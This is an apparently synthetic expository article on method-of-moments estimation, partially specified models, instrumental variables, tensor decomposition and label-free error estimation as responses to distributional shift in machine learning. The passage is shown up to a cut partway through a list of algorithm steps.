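# Method of Moments and Partially Specified Models for Robustness to Distributional Shift

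## The 2016 proposal and its simplest case, linear regression

The method of moments uses averages to estimate the unknown numbers in a statistical model, called parameters. A moment is the average of a quantity, or of a product of quantities, over a distribution. For example, the mean height of a population is a moment, and so is the mean of height times weight. The statistician writes equations that link the parameters to moments, measures those moments in data, and solves for the parameters. A few averages are often enough, so the rest of the distribution can be left unspecified. A model that makes assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and none about the others is called a partially specified model.

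Economists developed most of this theory because nobody could write down a credible model of a whole economy. It entered AI safety in 2016 through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on accidents in machine learning by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. Section 7 proposes partially specified models as one response to distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The simplest example is a variant of linear regression.

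The 2016 proposal considers a model that is trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on another, p∗. Its developers have many labeled examples (inputs x with their correct outputs y) from p₀, but few or none from p∗. They want the model to often perform well on p∗ and to give some sign when it performs badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. Ordinary training doesn't ensure either. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones, and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office.

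### Two routes that ask for too much

One standard response is to assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each output given the input does not, so p₀(y|x) = p∗(y|x). Developers can then reuse their labeled data by weighting each training example by p∗(x)/p₀(x), so an input twice as common in use as in training counts double. The weighted average of the model's losses is an unbiased estimate of its risk (expected loss) on p∗. Developers can also retrain the model on the weighted data.

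Weighting works poorly when the training and test distributions are far apart. Suppose the training inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the test inputs follow the same curve moved d units to the right. The average squared weight is then e^(d²), and by the usual rule of thumb n weighted examples carry about as much information as n/e^(d²) unweighted ones. Ten thousand weighted examples are therefore equivalent to about 183 unweighted ones at d = 2, and to about one at d = 3. With many input variables, a distance of 2 is easy to reach, since a shift of half a unit in each of sixteen independent variables is enough. If the training inputs all lie between 0 and 1 and the test inputs between 1 and 2, every training example has weight zero and the method cannot be used.

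The second objection from Amodei and colleagues is probably the more serious one for safety. Nobody can check the covariate shift assumption without labels from p∗, which aren't available. If the assumption is false, the system may fail silently.

The other route is to assume a well-specified model, a model family that contains the true distribution. One member of the family is then best under both p₀ and p∗, and the only remaining error comes from estimating it with finite data. Theory published since 2016 has strengthened the case for this route. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, for a large class of well-specified models under covariate shift, no algorithm improves on plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make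 the observed training data most probable, without using p∗. Its excess risk is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples and the Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how precisely training and test data, respectively, would determine the parameters.

This quantity is easy to compute for a straight line with normally distributed noise. If the training inputs are uniform on [0,1], the trace is 2 when the test inputs are also uniform on [0,1] and 14 when they are uniform on [1,2]. A well-specified model therefore needs seven times as much data to predict equally well under the shift that made importance weighting unusable.

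All of this depends on the family containing the truth. When it does not, the model is mis-specified, and Ge and colleagues found that plain maximum likelihood is no longer optimal, while the weighted version is the best available in certain worst cases. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that the unweighted fit converges to the member of the family closest to the truth under the training distribution, which can be far from the best member for the test distribution.

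Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. Amodei and colleagues had considered the same idea, with neural networks and even the family of all Turing machines (idealized computer programs) as candidates, but were less sure. With finite data one can only learn among programs up to some length, and the process that generates the data may require a longer one. The 2023 theorem does not remove this worry, because its basic form assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the sample size is above a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. It is not obvious that a large neural network meets either condition.

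Amodei and colleagues also considered models of how the inputs are generated, which allow other assumptions, such as that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. These assumptions are easier to test because they have implications for unlabeled data. But the models are even more fragile under mis-specification, and they have a long record of poor results on partly labeled data.

### Assuming only the mean

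Partial specification starts by conceding that a fully well-specified family is probably out of reach. In the 2016 example, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise,

y = ⟨w∗, x⟩ + v, with E[v|x] = 0.

Here ⟨w∗, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own coefficient. One of the inputs can be the constant 1, which gives the line an intercept. The condition E[v|x] = 0 means that the noise averages out to zero at every input. Apart from finite variances, the model assumes nothing else about v, so the noise can be skewed, and it can be large at some inputs and small at others. Maximum likelihood would need a formula for the distribution of the noise at every input.

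The condition on the noise is enough to find w∗. If v averages to zero at every x, then x times v averages to zero as well:

E[xv] = E[x·E[v|x]] = 0.

Since v = y − ⟨w∗, x⟩, this gives a moment condition in quantities that the training data contain:

E[x(y − ⟨w∗, x⟩)] = 0.

There is one such equation for each input, and so one for each coefficient. The solution is w∗ = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[xy], where the inverse exists as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others. In that case w∗ is identifiable, meaning that the assumptions and the distribution of the observed data determine it uniquely. Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives ordinary least squares. The derivation shows that this familiar estimator can recover w∗ under weak assumptions.

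Now let the inputs change. Take any candidate w and expand its squared error under p∗:

E∗[(y − ⟨w, x⟩)²] = E∗[⟨w∗ − w, x⟩²] + 2E∗[⟨w∗ − w, x⟩v] + E∗[v²].

The middle term is zero, again because the noise averages to zero at every x. The last term does not depend on w. The first term is never negative and is zero at w = w∗. So w∗ minimizes the squared error under p∗, however much the inputs from p∗ differ from the training inputs.

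The argument needs E[v|x] = 0 to hold under p∗ too, with the same w∗. This assumption is weaker than covariate shift, since everything about the noise except its mean may change. However, E∗[v²], the error that remains even for the best predictor, may be much larger in use than in training, and the increase cannot be detected from the training data. Least squares here therefore gives good predictions on p∗ but no sign of when the predictions are bad, which Amodei and colleagues also wanted.

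They connected the idea to a view of machine learning "with contracts", in which a trained model, like ordinary software, comes with a definite guarantee about its behavior. One source of this view was *Two big challenges in machine learning*, a conference talk by Léon Bottou (2015), then at Facebook's AI laboratory. He compared a sorting routine with an object recognizer. The routine will sort even very strange data. The recognizer may have an error rate below 1% on a particular test set, but that guarantee lapses when the images change. Bottou called this a weak contract. Most machine learning implicitly assumes that the training and test distributions are identical, which is rarely true and hard to check. With a partially specified model, the two distributions have to agree only on the parts that the model specifies, which in the regression example is the mean of y at each x.

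### When the mean is wrong

The protection holds only when the assumptions do. Suppose y = x² with no noise, and the training inputs are uniform on [0,1]. Least squares gives the line x − 1/6, which fits the training data closely, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.0056. On inputs uniform on [1,2], the same line has a mean squared error of 241/180, or about 1.34, which is 241 times as large.

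Covariate shift holds in this example, because y is the same function of x throughout. The moment conditions also hold on the training data, because the residual v = x² − x + 1/6 averages to zero and is uncorrelated with x. But v does not average to zero at each x. It is 1/6 at both ends of the interval and −1/12 in the middle, so E[v|x] = 0 is false and the proof above no longer applies. The best line depends on the range of inputs, so there is no single w∗ to estimate. On [1,2], for example, the line 3x − 13/6 would have an error of only 1/180. More data does not fix this. When the relation is truly linear, the factor of seven multiplies an error that shrinks as n grows, but the error of 1.34 here does not shrink.

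### Instruments and a guarantee for bounded shifts

A hidden common cause can also make E[v|x] = 0 fail, even when the relation is a straight line. Suppose an economist wants to know how the price of fish affects the quantity people buy. Both go up before a holiday, so price is correlated with the noise, and least squares mixes the effect of price with the effect of holidays. The remedy is an instrument, a variable that moves the input and is otherwise unconnected to the output. Storms at sea might serve, since they raise the price without changing how much people want fish. Qu and Kwon (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation*, give the two requirements as moment conditions. With one input x and one instrument z, relevance means E[zx] ≠ 0 and exclusion means E[zv] = 0, and together they yield the coefficient E[zy]/E[zx]. With several instruments, two-stage least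 squares first predicts x from the instruments and then regresses y on the prediction. The generalized method of moments extends this to any model that implies equations of the form E[g(data, θ)] = 0. If there are more equations than parameters, no θ will satisfy all of them exactly in a sample, so the method picks the θ that minimizes a weighted sum of the squared sample averages of g. Limited-information maximum likelihood, which Anderson and Rubin published in 1949, applies maximum likelihood to one equation of a system and leaves the others unrestricted.

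Lars Peter Hansen worked out the general theory in 1982. His Nobel lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models* (Hansen, 2013), placed it in a tradition of "doing something without having to do everything". His main application was asset pricing. If investors choose well, an asset's price equals its expected payoff after a discount for time and risk. This relation does not determine how the economy behaves, but it supplies moment conditions that hold even if we are mistaken about the rest of the economy. The specified part still has to be right. In the fish example, if storms also kept shoppers at home, the exclusion condition would be false and the estimate biased. Qu and Kwon stress that there are fundamental limits on how far anyone can test whether such a condition holds.

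For many years econometricians valued these estimators mainly for recovering causal effects. A theorem by Jakobsen and Peters (2022), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, ties them directly to prediction under distributional shift. K-class estimators are a family, due to Henri Theil, with a single tuning number κ. Least squares is the case κ = 0, two-stage least squares is κ = 1, and limited-information maximum likelihood is the case where a formula computes κ from the data. For κ between 0 and 1, the estimator minimizes

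(least-squares loss) + κ/(1 − κ) × (instrument loss),

where the instrument loss measures how strongly the prediction errors correlate with a set of outside variables A. Jakobsen and Peters proved that, for any fixed κ from 0 up to but not including 1, the resulting coefficients have the smallest worst-case squared error over a definite set of shifts. The set contains every intervention that replaces A with new values uncorrelated with the system's noise, provided their mean square is at most 1/(1 − κ) times that of A in training. (With several variables in A, the bound applies in every direction.)

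As a small example of the trade-off, let x = a + u and y = x + u, where the outside variable a and the hidden variable u are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal coefficient of x is 1. Least squares gives 1.5, because x is correlated with u. Setting κ = 0.75, which guards against a fourfold increase in the mean square of a, gives 1.2. The expected squared errors are as follows.

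| Coefficient on x | Mean square of a is 1 (training) | Mean square of a is 4 | Mean square of a is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (least squares) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 6.50 |
| 1.2 (κ = 0.75) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| 1.0 (causal) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the shift strength it was designed for, the coefficient in the middle row beats the other two, and no other coefficient does better. Under much stronger shifts, the causal coefficient does best of the three. When nothing shifts, the protection reduces accuracy without any benefit.

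The theorem holds even if A affects y directly, which would make A an invalid instrument for estimating causal effects. It requires that the system be linear, that nothing else in the system influence A, and that the shift come through A. The user must also fix κ in advance, and so commit to a view of how large the shifts will be. Jakobsen and Peters state that the result does not cover a κ chosen from the data, as in limited-information maximum likelihood or Wayne Fuller's variant of it. The 2016 proposal listed limited-information maximum likelihood among its promising tools, but the robustness guarantee applies to related methods that fix κ in advance.

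Some evidence from practice is more encouraging than the list of conditions might suggest. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases on three continents. Anchor regression coincides with a fixed-κ K-class estimator when A is excluded from the prediction equation. If A records only which database a patient comes from, the method penalizes any model whose average error differs between databases. The concern was correlations created by treatment policy. For example, doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to very ill patients, so the drugs are correlated with death, and the strength of that correlation depends on the hospital's habits. The tasks included predicting circulatory failure eight hours ahead and acute kidney injury 48 hours ahead. For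 most of the study, Londschien and colleagues kept three unusual databases out of training, including one from a children's hospital in China.

The penalty improved predictions in new hospitals, mostly in those least like the training data, and the gains seemed to hold even when the data violated the theorem's assumptions about A. This is notable because large comparisons have often found that methods of this type fail to beat simple baselines. Londschien and colleagues also built a nonlinear version from decision trees, but the guarantee doesn't extend to it, apart from a preliminary result for an infinitely strong penalty. They rely instead on intuition from the linear case, and on trees predicting constant values outside the range of their training data, which prevents extreme predictions there.

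### Surplus moments as a check

Another advantage of partial specification, in theory, is that a model with more moment conditions than parameters can be tested. If the model is right, a single set of parameters should satisfy all the conditions, up to sampling noise, and Hansen's J-statistic measures how far the data are from this. In the x² example, if E[v|x] = 0 were true, the residual would be uncorrelated with every function of x, including x². For the fitted line, the average of x²v is 1/180 instead of zero, and a test would detect this with enough data, even without labels from [1,2]. The test would not detect the problem if the relation were straight on [0,1] and bent only afterwards.

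Economists seldom use the check. In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) found 36 papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that fitted models by the generalized method of moments or related methods. Of these, 22 had surplus conditions, but only 3 reported a J-test. Far more, 25, plotted or otherwise displayed the gap between the data's moments and the model's and let readers judge it by eye.

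Andrews and colleagues think this happens because economists mostly assume their models are wrong and learn little from a test that confirms it, not because they are careless. But when a model is mis-specified, the choice of moments changes what the estimator estimates. In the x² example, where there is no true slope, requiring the residual to be uncorrelated with x gives a slope of 1, while requiring it to be uncorrelated with x² gives 16/15. A researcher who can choose the moments and weights therefore has some freedom to choose the answer. Andrews and colleagues proved that the J-statistic measures this freedom when the mis-specification is about as large as the sampling error, and they recommend reporting it even when nobody intends to run the test. The survey is a caution for anyone hoping to use these methods for safety, because economists know them best and can use them to detect a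 false assumption, but usually don't.

Amodei and colleagues were guarded about the approach. Some work had begun in machine learning, on moment methods for models with hidden variables and on estimating a model's error from unlabeled data, but almost all the development had taken place in econometrics. They left open whether partially specified models can handle the complex situations of modern machine learning, or whether the approach is inherently limited to simple situations or conservative predictions.

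## Recovering hidden parameters from moments by tensor decomposition

Least squares does not provide this warning, so it has to come from data on p∗, where labels are scarce or absent. Developers can treat the missing label as a latent variable, a quantity in the model that is not observed. Moments of the observed data can sometimes determine how those data depend on the latent variable. The assumption of conditional independence makes this possible. It states that, given the latent variable, one signal about it carries no further information about another.

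### Three classifiers and no labels

Suppose classifiers A, B and C sort the same unlabeled images into two classes, a setting that Dawid and Skene formalized in 1979. A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%. Each is equally accurate on both classes, and their errors are independent. The task is to recover these unknown accuracies from the classifiers' votes alone.

Code each vote v as +1 or −1, and the true label y in the same way. The product vy is +1 when the classifier is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average a = E[vy] is twice the accuracy minus one. That makes 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. Computing a directly would take labels, but the labels cancel when we multiply the votes of two classifiers, because y² = 1:

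E[v_A v_B] = E[(v_A y)(v_B y)] = a_A a_B.

The last step uses the independence of the errors. The left side needs only votes. With enough images, the pairwise averages come out at 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. These are three equations in three unknowns, and for A they give

a_A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8,

which is an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation recovers B and C. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use this formula for weak supervision, the practice of training models on labels from noisy sources such as hand-written rules. Because the formula needs no iterative fitting, their system estimated the sources' accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier ones.

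Two classifiers would not be enough, because an average of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%. Even with three, the equations don't determine the sign, since three classifiers that were wrong as often as these are right would produce the same averages. The user therefore has to assume that the classifiers mostly beat chance.

Now suppose A and B share some errors, so that both are wrong on 5% of the images instead of 2%. Their individual accuracies stay the same, and C remains independent of both. The average for A and B rises from 0.48 to 0.60, and the other two averages do not change.

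| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 94.7% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 83.5% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 67.9% |

The formula overestimates the accuracy of the classifiers that err together and underestimates that of the independent one, because it treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy. More images would not fix this. If the two classes are equally common and the shared errors are equally likely in each, no test on the votes can detect the problem either, because three independent classifiers with the accuracies in the last column would produce exactly the same distribution of votes.

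A fourth classifier would supply surplus moments of the kind Hansen's J-statistic uses. Suppose D is independent of the rest and right 75% of the time. The triplet A, C, D gives A an accuracy of 90%, while the triplet A, B, D gives 94.7%, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Fu and colleagues' method instead takes as input a graph of which sources depend on each other, forms triplets only from sources that the graph treats as independent, and takes the mean or median of the resulting estimates. If the graph is wrong, the error can return.

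### From pairs to triples

The example assumed that each classifier is equally accurate in both classes. Without this assumption, there are seven unknowns: two accuracies for each of the three classifiers and the share of one class. The averages of the three individual votes and of their three pairwise products give six equations, and the average of the product of all three votes gives the seventh.

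*A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade, 2012) and *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) develop this idea into a general method for any number of classes. Their simplest case is a collection of documents. Each document has one of k topics, and topic j has probability w_j. Given the topic, the words are drawn independently from that topic's word probabilities, a vector μ_j with one entry per vocabulary word. The topic is latent, and each word is a view, meaning one part of the input that gives a separate signal about the latent variable.

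Let M₂ be the table whose entry (a, b) is the probability that a document's first word is a and its second is b. Let M₃ be the corresponding three-way table for the first three words. Within a topic the probabilities multiply, and averaging over topics gives

M₂ = Σ w_j μ_j ⊗ μ_j,

M₃ = Σ w_j μ_j ⊗ μ_j ⊗ μ_j.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of all products of the vectors' entries. A three-way table like this is a tensor, and tensor decomposition splits it into a sum of simple products, one for each class. We can estimate the left sides of the equations by counting pairs and triples of words, and the unknowns are all on the right.

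The views can be of different kinds, such as three different classifiers, or the text, sound and pictures of one video. Each view t then has its own class means μ_{t,j}, and the three-way table becomes Σ w_j μ_{1,j} ⊗ μ_{2,j} ⊗ μ_{3,j}. The pairwise tables determine a linear transformation of two of the views that turns this into the symmetric form above.

M₂ alone does not determine the topics. It factors as M₂ = AAᵀ, where the columns of A are √w_j μ_j. For any rotation R, AR gives the same table, because (AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. Probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out many rotations but not all. Anandkumar and colleagues' paper on mixture models gives a numerical example, taken from a 1996 result by Chang, with two topics and a vocabulary of two words, here called "ball" and "vote".

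| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic weights | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.706 and 0.294 |
| Probability of "ball" in each topic | 0.250 and 0.750 | 0.661 and 0.113 |
| First two words are both "ball" | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| First three words are all "ball" | 0.219 | 0.205 |

The two models give every pair of words the same probability, so no number of two-word documents could distinguish them. Three-word documents can, although the gap is small. Using only the last row, it takes about 3,400 documents for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

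The three-way table removes the freedom to rotate. For the perpendicular unit vectors e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), the sum e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂ is the identity matrix, as it is for every other perpendicular pair of unit vectors. With triple products, the top corner entry of the sum is 1 for e₁ and e₂ but only about 0.71 for the same pair turned clockwise by 45 degrees. The decomposition is unique apart from the order of the classes, which unlabeled data can't settle because they don't contain the class names.

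Uniqueness depends on a rank condition, which requires every class to have positive probability and the class means to be linearly independent, so no topic's word distribution can be a mixture of the others'. When the views differ in kind, the condition applies to each view separately. If C guessed at random in the classifier example, the A–C and B–C averages would both be zero, and the formula for A would divide zero by zero. A classifier that cannot tell two of ten classes apart also violates the condition, however accurate it is on the other eight.

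A near miss is also costly. The guarantee in the mixture paper asks for a number of documents proportional to

k⁷ / (σ_k(M)⁶ σ_k(M₂)⁴),

where M is the matrix of topic vectors and σ_k, the k-th largest singular value, shrinks to zero as the condition fails. Halving σ_k(M) multiplies the requirement by 64, even before the change in M₂. These are worst-case bounds, and practice may be kinder, but they show how quickly similar classes become hard to separate.

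### Whitening and power iteration

Uniqueness does not by itself provide a way to find the classes. The method in the tensor paper begins with whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the class vectors perpendicular. From the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M₂ one computes a matrix W such that WᵀM₂W is the k × k identity matrix. Substituting the formula for M₂ gives

Σ (√w_j Wᵀμ_j)(√w_j Wᵀμ_j)ᵀ = I.

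The k vectors v_j = √w_j Wᵀμ_j live in k dimensions and their products sum to the identity, so they must be perpendicular and of length 1. Applying W to all three sides of M₃ then gives a small k × k × k table,

T = Σ (1/√w_j) v_j ⊗ v_j ⊗ v_j.

The eigenvalues of T are λ_j = 1/√w_j, so rarer classes have larger eigenvalues. For class weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the eigenvalues are 2 and about 1.155.

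The tensor power iteration finds the vectors v_j one at a time. It starts from any vector θ of length 1, multiplies T by θ along two of its three sides to get a new vector, rescales that vector to length 1, and repeats. In coordinates along v₁ and v₂, which the algorithm does not need, one step turns θ = (c₁, c₂) into (λ₁c₁², λ₂c₂²) before rescaling. Starting from (0.6, 0.8), the iteration moves to about (0.70, 0.72), then (0.85, 0.52), then (0.98, 0.21). After a fourth step, the component along v₂ is less than 0.03.

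The iteration started closer to v₂ but went to v₁, because it converges to the vector with the larger λⱼcⱼ, and here λ₁c₁ is 1.2 and λ₂c₂ is 0.92. The ratio of the smaller product to the larger is 0.77 at the start, and each step squares it, to 0.59, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.015, so a few steps are enough. At (0.5, 0.866) the two products are equal and the iteration stays where it is, but a small perturbation sends it to v₁ or v₂. Anandkumar and colleagues proved that the iteration reaches one of the v_j with probability one from a random starting point.

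Once the iteration converges to v₁, the class weight is the inverse square of the eigenvalue, 1/2² = 1/4. Undoing the whitening of v₁ and multiplying by the eigenvalue recovers the class mean μ₁. Subtracting 2 v₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ v₁ from the table and repeating the iteration yields v₂, with eigenvalue 1.155 and weight 3/4.

With real data, the table contains sampling error and may have no exact decomposition into perpendicular vectors. The procedure therefore runs the iteration from many random starts, keeps the best result, refines it, subtracts it and continues. If the error in T is at most ε, and ε is small enough relative to λ_min/k, this procedure finds every eigenvalue to within 5ε and every v_j to within 8ε/λ_j, with high probability. This guarantee holds even though each subtraction leaves a residue that could have spoiled all later rounds. The method in the mixture paper solves the same equations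 by summing the three-way table over one side with chosen weights and taking eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, but it amplifies errors by a factor that grows with the number of classes.

### What the method was for

Karl Pearson applied moments to such a problem in 1894, when he used the first six moments of a sample to separate a mixture of two bell curves. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) opens its discussion of moments with this example. His approach scales badly because more classes require higher moments, which are very noisy. Most practitioners turned to maximum likelihood, usually through expectation-maximization (EM). This algorithm alternates between estimating each example's class from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from those classes. Each round never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a set of parameters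 that no small change improves and that may be far from the best. For some models, including certain topic models, finding the true maximum is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can always find it.

Anandkumar and her coauthors wanted an efficient method with a guarantee. Their method uses only moments up to the third or fourth order, and the amount of data it needs grows polynomially with the number of classes, rather than exponentially as in earlier moment methods. In the tensor paper, they suggest improving the moment estimate with one step of Newton's method on the likelihood, which often gives the best accuracy that large samples allow.

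The same decomposition applies to a range of models. In a hidden Markov model, where an unseen state changes from one time step to the next, the past, present and future observations serve as three views of the present state. Latent Dirichlet allocation, in which each document mixes several topics, needs correction terms in M₂ and M₃. Mixtures of spherical Gaussians also need them, because each observation comes from a fresh draw of the class and there are no separate views to multiply. Independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals such as overlapping voices, uses fourth moments. The decomposition does not fit every model. For softmax mixtures, in which each class chooses among options with probabilities proportional to exponentials of scores, *The EM-algorithm and the Method of Moments in Softmax Mixture Models* (2024) obtains only approximate moment equations.

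The mixture paper also includes a small trial on articles from four internet newsgroups about computer graphics, baseball, cryptography and Christianity. The three views were words from the beginning, middle and end of each article, with a vocabulary of 5,441 words and k set to 25. The method produced recognizable word lists, such as "key, bit, chip, system, encrypt". It can therefore run on real text, where words are not truly independent given a topic, but the trial did not measure its accuracy or compare it with EM.

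Four years later, Amodei and colleagues noted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that machine learning researchers valued the method of moments mainly for avoiding local optima. They proposed valuing it for its ability to work from conditional independence alone, without a model of the full distribution. Steinhardt and Liang (2016) draw the same contrast in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, and their estimator of a model's error solves the same moment equations.

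In the general three-view model of their 2012 mixture paper, Anandkumar and colleagues specify only the mean of each view in each class. The views can be discrete, continuous or a mixture of both. Since the model does not specify a full distribution, there is no likelihood to maximize, and moments are the natural choice even with unlimited computing power. The same was true in the regression example, where only the mean of the noise mattered.

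However, the 2016 reading does not extend to every model on the list. The correction terms for spherical bell curves come from the shape of the noise, so they may be wrong if the noise has a different shape. The tensor paper also offered no guarantee for mis-specified models. Its evidence on this point is Anandkumar and colleagues' experience with topic models, where mis-specification affected convergence but the results could be "very reasonable" after a dozen or so iterations.

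### Class means with no formula for the classes

Zhang and Kileel (2022) took the partial approach further in *Moment Estimation of Nonparametric Mixture Models Through Implicit Tensor Decomposition*. Each example is a list of n measurements, such as a patient's results on n tests, and the latent class might be the patient's disease. Zhang and Kileel assume that the measurements are independent within each class, but each measurement can have any distribution with finite moments, and that distribution can differ between classes.

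If a, b and c are three different measurements, independence gives

E[x_a x_b x_c] = Σ w_j m_{j,a} m_{j,b} m_{j,c},

where m_{j,a} is the mean of measurement a in class j. Entries that repeat a measurement, such as E[x_a² x_b], are different. They involve the average of x_a² within each class, which depends on the spread as well as the mean. Zhang and Kileel therefore leave these entries out when they solve for the means, and decompose a table with holes in it. They proved that the remaining entries still determine the answer for almost all class means, provided that there are not too many classes. With 21 measurements, third moments suffice for up to ten classes, and fourth moments for up to 45.

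The weights and means then open the way to everything else about each measurement. Let g be any function of measurement a, for example one that equals 1 when x_a is below some threshold and 0 otherwise. Its average in class j, written g_j, satisfies

E[g(x_a) x_b] = Σ w_j g_j m_{j,b}

for every other measurement b. The weights and means are now known numbers, so these equations are linear in the g_j and easy to solve. Repeating this for many thresholds traces out the full distribution of x_a within each class, although nobody has assumed a formula for it.

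Zhang and Kileel solve for the means by alternating least squares, which adjusts one group of unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed. They proved that it converges when started near the solution. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the tensor power method, so local optima are again partly a concern. In their experiments the algorithm was competitive with the leading alternatives, and it avoids storing the three-way table, which would have a billion entries for a thousand measurements.

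The user must also supply the number of classes or estimate it by another method. Independence within each class remains the most demanding assumption. If a disease varies in severity, a very ill patient may score high on every test and a mildly ill one low on every test, so results are correlated even among patients with the same diagnosis. Treating mild and severe cases as separate classes could at least approximately restore independence, but it adds classes, and the moments can distinguish only a limited number.

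## Estimating a model's error without labels: Steinhardt and Liang

If the three signals about a hidden class are a model's own scores, solving the moment equations also gives the model's error. Unsupervised risk estimation means estimating a model's risk on a new distribution from unlabeled examples only. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian posed the problem formally in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I* (2010). Amodei and colleagues valued it because it can work even when accurate prediction is impossible. For example, a speech recognizer may be unable to transcribe well in a loud factory, but we can still correctly estimate that its risk is high.

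Estimating error without labels requires some assumption about p∗, because unlabeled data are compatible with any rule for assigning the labels. The methods below differ mainly in their assumptions.

### Votes, class frequencies and bell curves

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of doctors who assess the same patients, without knowing the right answers. In one case, five anaesthetists judged patients' fitness for surgery. With k possible states, each doctor has a k × k table of probabilities, with one entry for each combination of true state and answer. If the doctors' errors are independent given the patient's true state, these tables and the frequencies of the true states determine the probability of every possible set of answers. The model is then fully specified, so maximum likelihood applies.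 Dawid and Skene computed the estimates with EM, which they described as "slow but sure".

Donmez and colleagues showed that even one classifier can be enough to estimate error without labels if the user knows how common each class is. Suppose 75% of product reviews are positive, and a classifier with the same error rate on both classes labels 35% of them negative. If its accuracy is θ, it labels a share 0.25θ + 0.75(1 − θ) negative, and setting this to 0.35 gives θ = 0.8. If the classes were equally common, the share would be one half for every θ, so it could not be used to estimate θ.

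With several classifiers, one can also assume conditional independence and estimate all the accuracies jointly. Donmez and colleagues compared this with estimating each accuracy separately, using classifiers trained on 300 Amazon reviews from one product category and tested on others. The training error, which ignores the shift, was off by 22 to 30 percentage points on average, depending on the category. Separate estimates were off by 4 to 8 points and joint estimates by 8 to 10. Donmez and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to a violation of conditional independence.

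An error rate counts every mistake equally. Most training instead uses a continuous loss such as the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. Computing this loss takes the model's scores for all k classes, not just its top choice, and conditional independence does not specify how those scores are distributed within a class. A model that assumes only conditional independence is therefore partially specified when the loss is continuous. Estimating the missing distributions without assuming a formula for them would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with k.

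One solution is to assume a formula for the distribution of the model's scores. Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2011), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, study linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of many inputs. By the central limit theorem, such a sum tends to follow a bell curve within each class, even if the inputs are somewhat dependent. The unlabeled scores are then a mixture of two bell curves. Given the class frequencies, they estimate the means and variances of these curves by maximum likelihood, then integrate to get the average loss. On newsgroup articles whose subtopics differed between training and test data, the estimated log loss differed by 1.0% to 4.4% from the value computed from labels.

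The user can partly check this assumption by comparing a histogram of the unlabeled scores with the fitted curves. Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail for classifiers that put weight on only a few inputs. The method also becomes useless if the assumed class frequencies are far from the true ones.

### The three-view estimator

Steinhardt and Liang assume neither a bell curve nor known class frequencies. They assume that, under p∗, the input splits into three views x₁, x₂ and x₃ that are independent given the label y. They also require that the loss split in the same way:

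L = A(x) − (f₁(x₁, y) + f₂(x₂, y) + f₃(x₃, y)).

Here f_v(x_v, i) is the score that view v gives to class i, and A does not depend on the label. Logistic regression with the log loss has this form, where A is the logarithm of the normalizing sum that turns scores into probabilities. So does a set of three neural networks, one per view, whose scores are added before the probabilities are computed. The usual hinge loss, which support vector machines minimize, does not have this form, but a version applied to each view separately does. Each view can contain many inputs that depend on each other in any way, and the views need not be independent as long as their scores are.

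The unknowns are the class frequencies π_j and three conditional risk matrices, with entries

(M_v)_ij = E[f_v(x_v, i) | y = j].

Each entry is the average score that view v gives to class i when the true class is j. The risk depends only on the diagonal entries, where i = j:

R = E[A(x)] − Σ_j π_j [(M₁)_jj + (M₂)_jj + (M₃)_jj].

Unlabeled data give the first term directly. The algorithm finds the rest in four steps:

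1. Average the three score vectors, their pairwise products and their triple products over the unlabeled examples.
2. Apply tensor decomposition to these averages to recover the π_j and the M_v, with the classes in an unknown order.
3. Match the recovered classes to the label names in the way that gives the lowest risk. For ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible matchings, but a standard algorithm finds the best one in about k³ steps.
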